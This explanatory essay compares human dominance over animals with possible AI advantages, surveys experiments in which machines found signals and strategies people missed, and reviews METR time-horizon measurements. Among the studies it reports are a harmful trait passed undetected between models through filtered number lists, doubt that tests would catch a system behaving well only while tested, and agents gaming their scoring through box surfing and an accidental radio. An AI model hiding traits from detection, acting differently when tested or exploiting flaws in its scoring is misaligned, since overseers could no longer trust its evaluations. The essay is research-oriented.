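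The mayfly already detects polarized light correctly, so sharper eyes would not help it. The problem is its outdated model, an inherited rule that polarized light means water, which was reliable before people built roads.

Roads attract mayflies by accident, but hunters often use such traps deliberately. Swimming in schools protects many fish from predators, but Darimont and colleagues note that it also lets fishing boats net them in large numbers. Passenger pigeons in North America nested in colonies of millions, more than local predators could eat. In the 19th century, hunters learned by telegraph where a colony had settled, traveled there by train and shipped the birds to city markets. The last passenger pigeon died in a zoo in 1914. The hunters could exploit the birds' habit of nesting together without knowing the reason for it, as long as they knew it would continue.

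People, like other animals, have inherited responses that others can exploit, such as a taste for sugar. Understanding a trap is not always enough to escape it. A gambler may know the exact odds of a slot machine and still keep playing, so a trap can work even without a finding gap or a following gap.

### Reasoning or culture?

Researchers disagree about what gave humans their advantage. In 1987 the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", and the psychologist Steven Pinker developed the idea in 2010. Animals and plants protect themselves with speed, armor, thorns and poisons, which take many generations to evolve. People can find ways around these defenses much faster, for example by digging a pit where deer come to drink or soaking the poison out of a root, and can devise new methods before the prey or plant evolves a response. Pinker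 thinks this kind of reasoning evolved together with language and cooperation, because know-how is more useful to people who can share it.

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich replied in 2011 that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in most of the places people live. They point to John Franklin's British expedition, whose ships got stuck in ice near King William Island in Arctic Canada in 1846. All 129 men eventually died, in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries. The explorers had every reason to think hard, but they didn't know how to hunt seals through the ice or make the right clothing from skins. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned such skills from the local Inuit, and sailed on.

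In this account, knowledge accumulates because people copy successful methods, add small improvements and pass them on. They don't need to understand why a method works. In Fiji, taboos forbid pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating certain fish. Joseph Henrich and Natalie Henrich (2010) found that these fish are likely to carry a dangerous toxin, and estimated that the taboos cut the risk of fish poisoning by about 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding. Some women explained the taboos differently, saying that eating shark would give the baby rough skin.

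In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared individual reasoning with the ability to learn from others by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical tasks, such as keeping track of hidden food or judging quantities, children and chimpanzees both scored 68% and orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or working out what someone was trying to do, children scored 74%, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%. The gap was especially wide when the subjects had to learn from a demonstration.

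These results suggest that children learn well from others before they reason better than apes about objects, as the cultural account predicts. But the experimenters were human, so only the children were learning from their own species. Children of that age still have most of their intellectual growth ahead of them, so the equal scores on physical tasks do not mean that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well.

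The timing also supports the cultural explanation. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that human power grew over this period mainly because people exchanged knowledge and built tools such as books and telescopes, rather than because their brains changed. But chimpanzees also learn from one another, and their tools have stayed simple, so some difference between individual human and chimpanzee minds probably had to come first. The cultural and individual explanations disagree mostly about how much a person could achieve with reasoning alone.

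### What each account implies for AI

If individual reasoning was decisive for humans, a single AI system that reasoned better than people about cause and effect could gain a similar advantage over them without a society of its own. But people can respond much faster than prey evolve. Suppose deer need 100 generations of five years each, or about 180,000 days, to evolve a defense against a new kind of trap. A hunter may need only one day to think of the next trap. An AI system that did a year of human work in a week would be about 50 times as fast as people. That is a large advantage, but thousands of times smaller than the hunter's.

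If culture was decisive, the speed at which AI systems can accumulate and share knowledge matters most. A human expert needs 20 or 30 years of upbringing and training, and much of what they know is lost when they die. Developers can copy a trained AI system, including everything it has learned, in minutes. Russell expects every general-purpose AI system to have access to all human knowledge and skills, so it could do without the teams of specialists that people need for large projects.

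But copying does not produce new knowledge. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers with the same software and computing power in 1950 would have had far less to train a model on. To go beyond what people know, AI systems must often test their ideas in the world, and a crop trial takes a season however fast the experimenter thinks. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. And people can copy what AI systems discover if they can understand it.

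Vinding thinks the cultural account makes it unlikely that one AI system will suddenly become far more capable than the rest of the world, because human power never came from a single brain. This is a reasonable objection to scenarios about one brilliant, isolated machine. It is weaker against thousands of copies that work together and pool their results, because such a group could accumulate knowledge much as a human society does.

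### Where humans differ from gorillas

Humans dominate chimpanzees, but *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that cleverer animals do not usually seem to dominate others. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than leopards, but leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees do little to reshape their surroundings. Humans may have crossed a threshold that no other species has reached. The essay concludes that nobody knows whether there is another threshold above humans.

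Vinding argues that the crucial step can happen only once. Humans went from having no science to having theories that explain most of what they see around them, and from no accumulated technology to a great deal. An AI system could improve on both but could not repeat that step. Vinding also cites chess as evidence that humans are not near the bottom of the scale. A beginner is rated about 300, the best human rating ever is 2,882, and estimates for perfect play are around 3,600, so the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner.

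The same numbers show how much a small remaining distance can matter. Under the rating formula, a player who is 700 points weaker than an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)) ≈ 0.017,

or less than 2% of the available points. So even if the largest step is in the past, the next one could be enough to decide almost every contest. Chess may be a poor guide, though, because neither player can leave the game, find allies or change the rules.

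Another objection is that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to call a machine smarter than a human. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, which is "cold comfort" to animals that survive only because people allow it. The memory claim is uncertain, since people who practiced a well-known memory task long enough have matched the best chimpanzee. But Russell's reply does not depend on that claim, because an agent can lose control of its future to another that is worse at some things.

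Humans also have advantages over AI systems that gorillas never had over humans. People design AI systems, choose what they learn and decide whether to release them. They can also run the same system through thousands of tests, examine its internal workings and retrain it. Whether this is enough depends on how well they understand the results, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests would expose a capable system that had a reason to behave well in them. Transpolitica notes that people control stronger animals through technology, numbers and cunning. People would at first have more machines and greater numbers than any AI system, but the system might learn to operate the machines and could increase its numbers much faster than people can.

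Language and institutions are probably a larger difference. Gorillas that lose their forest cannot warn gorillas elsewhere, go to court or agree on a common defense. People can do all of these, and can also make rules for AI systems before a conflict begins. These abilities help only if people recognize a danger and agree about it in time, which they have often failed to do with slower threats.

Some species thrive despite human efforts to get rid of them. People began poisoning rats with warfarin around 1950, and by 1958 some rats on Scottish farms were resistant to it. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) says that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, although they have since eradicated a cattle disease too. Most microbes are still here. White-tailed deer have a greater total weight than any other wild land mammal species, according to Scientific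 American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals*, and wild boar have benefited from the loss of wolves.

So an intelligent species does not automatically get rid of everything it dislikes. But rats and microbes survive mainly because they breed quickly and are small and hard to find. People cared enough about the seabirds of South Georgia, an island in the South Atlantic, to drop poison bait from helicopters, and they had cleared the island of rats by 2018. Rats survive in cities partly because doing the same there would be expensive. Humans are much more like gorillas than rats in that they are large, breed slowly and occupy land that other agents might want.

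Animals can also do well because people want them to. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's gray wolf population has grown by more than 1,800% since the early 1960s, and the beaver population by more than 16,000%, as people became more tolerant of them. Cattle are numerous because they are useful to people. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* suggests that humans and AI might settle into an exchange in which each provides something the other needs. The animal examples are mixed evidence for this. Wolves recovered because human preferences changed, which the wolves did little to cause, and being useful does not guarantee cattle a long or pleasant life.

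### Could people understand anything explained to them?

The physicist David Deutsch gives a more optimistic reason to think that humans are unlike gorillas. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that any mind can understand because they can create explanations and use external memory, such as paper or a computer. An AI system might think faster or hold more in memory, but people can use machines to extend their own speed and memory. On this view, humans could learn to follow anything an AI system understands, given enough teaching.

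The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) draw a similar idea from computing. Once a machine passes a fairly low threshold of complexity, it can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. Better hardware makes it faster but doesn't expand the set of problems it can solve in principle. They suggest that humans, with language and writing, have passed a comparable threshold that chimpanzees have not.

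In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued the opposite, that every kind of mind has built-in limits. A mind is "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to an understanding of it. Monkeys are closed to much that humans can understand, and McGinn saw no reason why humans, whose brains also evolved, should be an exception. He suggested that humans are closed to the link between the brain and consciousness. People know their experiences through introspection, which doesn't reveal the brain, and observing the brain doesn't reveal experiences. McGinn thought neither method could supply a concept that connects the two.

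The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that people can understand the questions McGinn says they cannot answer, whereas monkeys aren't puzzled by electrons because they cannot even understand the question. Robin Hanson, an economist whom Vinding quotes, makes a related point about goldfish, which fail to understand humans because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly, and their sciences of mind, economics and game theory already apply to minds very different from their own.

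This is a good reason to reject the comparison with goldfish, but general principles may not reveal a particular plan. For example, the speed of light limits how quickly a computer the size of a solar system could send a message, and a person can calculate that limit without knowing what the message means.

The analogy with computers also has a gap, because carrying out the steps of a program is different from understanding it. Suppose an AI system performs a trillion arithmetic operations to choose one word. A person working with a pencil, doing one operation per second without sleep, would take about 32,000 years to arrive at the word and might still not know why the system chose it. Deutsch's claim is about explanations, which are much shorter than the full calculation. Some successful strategies may have no short explanation and depend instead on millions of small facts that no person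 could keep in mind at once.

Neither side can easily prove its case. If humans were unable to understand an idea, they couldn't produce it as an example. When a person fails to understand something, a defender of universality can always answer that the person needed more time. People also vary widely in what they can learn in a lifetime, although a society may need only a few members who understand a danger, as long as the others trust them.

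Having more time to think helps people little if the consequences arrive before they finish. Another commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* imagines waking for only one day a month while everyone else lives as usual. After a few waking days, the sleeper would probably be overwhelmed by what had happened, even though the others were no more intelligent. People would be in a similar position in a world run by AI systems that worked 30 times as fast as they do.

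Financial markets have already produced an example with much simpler programs. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down by about 9%. Prices recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Regulators published an explanation that people could follow, but it took them nearly five months.

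## Experiments in which machines used signals and strategies people had missed

Deutsch and McGinn disagreed about whether people could come to understand anything that another mind understands. No experiment can settle this for all minds, but machines have already used signals and strategies that people had missed. Researchers can study what people overlooked in each case and whether people understood it afterward.

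### The circuit that became a radio

Around 2000 the engineer Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose voltage rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell supplied only ten transistors. A program wired them together through a board of electronic switches, scored each circuit, and combined the wiring of the best ones to make the next generation.

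Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well but gave only a weak, irregular signal. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), conclude that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Layzell had rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give evolution something to build on, because transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance. Each test took only two milliseconds, and a radio signal could stay steady that long.

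Layzell had given the circuits no sensors, so the input they gained was unplanned. It was useless for making an oscillator, and the method presumably worked only while the computers were on.

The researchers could later explain the radio, which exploited the scoring rule, fairly well. One clue was that the output voltage of many of these circuits rose when someone held a hand nearby, which suggested a very sensitive input. The real oscillators Layzell wanted were more puzzling. Replacing one oscillator's transistors with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected did not oscillate at all. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

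Bird and Layzell argue that a simulated circuit could never have acquired such a sensor, because programmers decide in advance what a simulated agent can detect. This is a good reason to expect machines in the physical world to find signals that no simulation would reveal.

### Sex and race in medical images

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on retinal photographs from more than 284,000 patients. They mainly wanted to predict the risk of heart disease, but the network could also tell a patient's sex. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it correctly identified which was the man's 97% of the time. Eye doctors had examined such photographs for generations without knowing that they revealed a patient's sex.

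In 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues looked for the cues that let a neural network tell male from female eyes. They trained their own network and studied images that highlighted the areas most important to its answers. They then listed 14 possible differences between the sexes and tested them on two new sets of photographs. The tests confirmed five, including that men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and were darker around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The team then taught 26 ophthalmologists to look for these features. The doctors had done no better than chance before the training, and their scores rose by about 2.6 standard deviations after it.

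This was at least partly a gap in finding the signal, since the doctors could use it once they were shown where to look. But the five features may not be the ones the network relies on most, and it could still be using others that nobody has identified.

Researchers have had more trouble explaining what networks detect in X-rays. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists cannot do from X-rays. Given chest X-rays from a Black patient and a patient of another race, for instance, the networks picked out the Black patient at least 91% of the time. The obvious explanations did not account for this result. Body mass index alone, for example, gave the right answer 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The networks even worked on images that the team had filtered until people could no longer recognize them as X-rays.

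In 2024 William Lotter showed that the networks may predict race partly from how hospitals take and process the images. Changing the contrast or the field of view shifted their predictions. That part of the signal would come from the equipment and the dataset rather than the patients' bodies, and it may disappear at a hospital that uses other settings. Researchers still can't fully explain the signal. Doctors know the information is there but can't point to it on an image, so they can't tell by looking whether a diagnostic program is using it.

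None of these networks has a broad model of the world. Each turns an image into a few numbers and doesn't predict the effects of actions. They detect signals people miss because they were trained on far more labeled images than any doctor could compare.

### A trait passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found a signal that people could not see even when they knew it was there. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI language model, to love owls, then had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any list that contained anything besides numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning.

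Harmful traits spread in the same way. The team started with a model whose earlier training had made it give hostile and dangerous answers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. A copy trained on the filtered lists still gave such answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on lists from ordinary models. Neither people nor language models could detect the traits by examining the lists.

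The effect generally requires both models to have started with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A simple case shows why. Suppose the trait has moved the first model's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs then change by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the second model takes one small training step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two movements is

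Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0,

so the second model never moves away from the first, whatever the outputs are about.

People therefore understand the general mechanism but cannot decode a particular list. Later in 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that most of the effect came from rare points in the data where models with different preferences would have written different things. Rewording the prompts was usually enough to stop the effect. The lists give no advantage to humans, or to machines that did not start as copies of the model that wrote them.

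### Surfing on boxes

A simulator can allow things its programmers overlooked. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders gained a point if the seekers could see none of them and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers' score was the opposite. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare. The agents received no reward for using the objects.

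After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the area before building. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in total, seekers were climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, so an agent standing on a box could grip it and move it. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built a shelter.

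The researchers had written the rules that made the trick possible and understood it once they saw it, so the gap was in finding it. The agents found it by playing an enormous number of games. At one minute per game, 380 million games would take a person more than 700 years. The agents used model-free learning, and their skills were narrow. On five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, agents trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than other agents on three and no better on the other two.

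Box surfing would not work outside the simulator. Like the use of radio waves, it scored points by exploiting a flaw in the test, and it is weak evidence of what the agents could achieve elsewhere. But software, tax codes and market rules also have unintended flaws, and an agent that searches a simulator thoroughly enough to find its flaws might find some of those too.

### Strange moves in familiar games

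Such flaws are much less of a problem in board games, because everyone knows the rules and they define the whole environment. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to use this move only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo's network, which had learned from human games, estimated the probability of a person playing it there at about one in 10,000.

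*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from people who watched AlphaGo play the move. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, a DeepMind researcher, spent the next hour or two with colleagues in London debating what AlphaGo's plan could be. Silver credits the move with winning the game and says that such moves are now part of Go knowledge. A single game is weak evidence of how good a move is, but there is better evidence that people learned from programs like AlphaGo. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play, as measured by a modern Go program, improved markedly after AlphaGo's victory, and players made more moves that nobody had tried before. Players may have memorized some of the program's openings,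 which would account for part of the gain.

AlphaGo had a perfect model of the rules of Go, so it could simulate any sequence of moves exactly, but it had no model of anything outside the game.

Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four top professionals over 20 days in January 2017. Brown said in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that the team gave the players a log each evening of every hand Libratus had held. Poker players normally see perhaps a third of the hands that reach the end, but even with this extra information the professionals could not catch up in time. Libratus was also improving, because it worked overnight to repair weaknesses the players had found. It often bet many times the amount already in the pot. Experts had associated such bets with bad players, but many top players now use them. During the match, the professionals faced a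 following gap, which more study later narrowed.

Sometimes people understand a strategy and choose not to use it. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays a version of the war game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk to one another. When it played Germany, it often built a navy and left its border with France almost undefended. The French player usually did not attack, apparently because a German fleet seemed no threat to France. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with Meta on a later system, told Dharna and colleagues that experienced players could probably raise their average results by copying this opening. He adopted some of the program's ideas but not the full opening, which felt too risky to him. The program maximized its average result, while Zijlstra also wanted to avoid losing games that were going well. This difference in goals, rather than a gap in world models or planning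 horizons, explains their different choices.

Fog of War chess helps separate what a player observes from how the player uses it. Players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, describe Obscuro, a program that plays better than the best people. Obscuro has no better view of the board than its opponent, but it keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million, and samples a few hundred to analyze at each move. It also saves time by dropping a position if it knows that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled that position out. A person could check whether a single position belongs on the list, but nobody could keep track of a million during a game.

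### Lookahead inside a network

AlphaGo and Obscuro search through possible moves explicitly. Other networks play well without a search program, and researchers have examined whether they still look ahead internally. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, with its search switched off. They chose puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not. A simple statistical model could predict the best move for the player's following turn from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. To check whether the network used this information, they altered its activity at the square where that later move would land, which damaged its choice of first move much more than altering most other squares did. Diogo Cruz found in 2025 that the same network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this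 varied greatly between positions.

Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) found something similar in an agent that had learned Sokoban by model-free learning. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a box pushed into a corner is usually stuck for good, so one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network's activity indicated which squares the agent would later push each box across. When the researchers inserted a different route into the network, the agent tended to follow it. In 2024 Adrià Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had noticed that such an agent often made pointless moves at the start of a puzzle, and made fewer of them when given extra computing time before its first move. The agent seems to have used these moves to gain time to plan.

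The chess and Sokoban experiments are stronger evidence of planning than Simmons-Edler and colleagues had for their foraging agent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could predict where the agent would go, while the chess and Sokoban researchers changed the internal plan and saw the behavior change. Their results also mean that people can't rule out foresight in a system just because it contains no search program and nobody trained it to predict. However, both networks look ahead only within their own game.

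*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, reports that many human chess concepts are present inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned entirely by playing itself. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations". That description may be too strong, because the last layers have to produce a move and may drop information that isn't needed for that.

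### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players, all of whom have held world championship titles.

At each position AlphaZero's network has an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction *v* in the space of these states. They compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with one that it rejected, and looked for a direction in which the preferred line scored higher at every step *t*:

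v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ.

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the network's states *t* moves into the preferred and rejected lines. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. The researchers favored directions that involved only a few of the numbers.

The researchers then filtered the candidates in two steps. They first kept only the concepts that a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns in human games described them at least as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games did.

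In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the black king's defenses, which made the seemingly wasteful detour worthwhile. Several moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move.

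Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to the grandmasters. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
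| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their comments suggest that they understood many of the solutions. One called a plan a "very nice idea which is hard to spot", which describes a finding gap well. Even so, they missed more than half of the new puzzles, though applying ideas to new positions is a harder test than following a strategy someone else has laid out.

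The sample is very small. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, got worse on two and stayed the same on three. If teaching had no effect and each change was equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, there would be about a 5% chance that at least eight of the ten changes were improvements. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the standard error calculated from their counts is at least 0.3. They describe the study as only a proof of concept.

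The lack of a control group may matter more. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, examples of a concept worked better than random positions from AlphaZero's games. They didn't run this comparison with the grandmasters, who may have learned only that AlphaZero tends to prefer odd, patient moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players already look for unusual ideas.

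The selection of concepts also favored success, because the researchers had already discarded almost everything that seemed hard to teach. The study suggests that the best human players can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it can't show how many. It also doesn't show whether weaker players could learn the same ideas. More time and better teaching might help. The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves, but Dharna and colleagues point out that newer models can produce English explanations of their actions. Such explanations would be useful only if they matched the real reasons for the moves.

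### Whether people keep what they learn

In a larger experiment, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could learn a strategy from a machine and pass it on (*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, 2025). The 1,155 participants played a game in which they moved ten times through a network of linked places. Each link gained or lost them points, and they could see only the links from places they had already visited. A cautious player could collect up to 200 points on every move, for a total of 2,000. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 first to reach links worth 400 each, for a total of up to 2,650. With these maximum scores, the best strategy pulls ahead only on the seventh move.

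The researchers arranged the players in 30 groups, each with five generations of eight. In half the groups, three of the first eight players were machines. People in later generations saw the scores of several players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched that player's moves.

Of 600 people in the groups without machines, one discovered the best strategy, and four others then learned it. In all 15 groups with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it. In nine of the groups, people still used it in the last generation, long after the machines were gone. In each generation after the first, between about 30% and 50% of the people in these groups could state in writing that accepting losses early is worthwhile. This is strong evidence of a finding gap, because people rarely discovered the strategy themselves but could learn and retain it.

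The experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues is weaker evidence that machines have more foresight. The machines used model-free learning with a discount factor of 0.99 and did no explicit planning. They had played 20,000 practice rounds on 1,000 networks, which took about five minutes, while people in the first generation had practiced on six networks. Nobody could see the large rewards in advance, so players had to find them by chance, and people avoided the early losses more than random play would have. More practice might have helped people, although Brinkmann and colleagues found no clear sign that practice reduced their aversion to these losses.

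The researchers also had to adjust the difficulty before the experiment would work. In pilot studies, people found simple strategies without help. When a strategy required a long, exact sequence of moves, they could not learn it well enough in the time available to pass it on, even though the game was small. The published result comes from strategies of intermediate difficulty, which machines find easily and people can still learn.

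### Superhuman players with simple weaknesses

A system can be far better than people at a game and still miss something an ordinary player would notice. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring while KataGo failed to respond to the danger. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, although it did not play Go especially well itself.

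Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned this strategy from the program's games and in 2023 used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program without a computer's help. The program he learned from had found the weakness by playing KataGo repeatedly, much as the seekers found box surfing, but this discovery helped a person beat a superhuman machine.

The weakness has been hard to remove. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses, including further training against the attack. The defenses stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

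## How long AI agents can now pursue a task

Agents that run on language models can take on many kinds of work. The most widely quoted measure of how far they get is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

### How METR measures a time horizon

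METR pays professionals to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives unusually slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents attempt each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people.

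METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. In a simple form, a model with time horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ],

where *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half whatever the value of *b*. If *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

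Length is only one of the things that make a task hard for a model. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months. The paper puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026).

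The growth rate of AI agents' time horizons is better established than any one agent's horizon. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year.

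In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. METR leaves out people's failed attempts, for example, and including them raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling time.

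The same proportional increase in task length can also mean different amounts of progress, depending on the starting length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks which take them two minutes. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours. This casts some doubt on the early part of the trend, but the growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes.

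### A long task can consist of short decisions

A time horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works or how far ahead it plans. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

Suppose an agent plans only one step ahead, each step corresponds to a minute of human work, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task. If the agent makes such a mistake in 1.4% of steps, its time horizon is 50 minutes. If it cuts that rate to 0.04%, its time horizon rises to about 27 hours, even though it still plans only one step ahead. Software development suits this way of working because an agent can run a program, read the error message and try again.

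METR excludes some work that is long without being difficult. For example, it would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Such work requires memory and persistence, and probably a good model of the system, as the theorem by Richens and colleagues would suggest. But it may not require the agent to foresee the tenth problem while working on the first.

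### Judgment and whole projects

Tasks that a program can score also tend to be tidier than most work. In November 2026 METR tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. It had models design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links the contrast with program-scored tasks to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success. This method works well when a computer can check the answer, but it is hard to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. Long plans are hard to check for the same reason, so training may improve long-range strategy more slowly than coding.

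Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes the trend by comparing OpenAI's and Google's internal figures for their own work with an estimate that converts general benchmark scores into METR-style horizons. The estimate for the best models in September 2026 was 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that the companies' models reached 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

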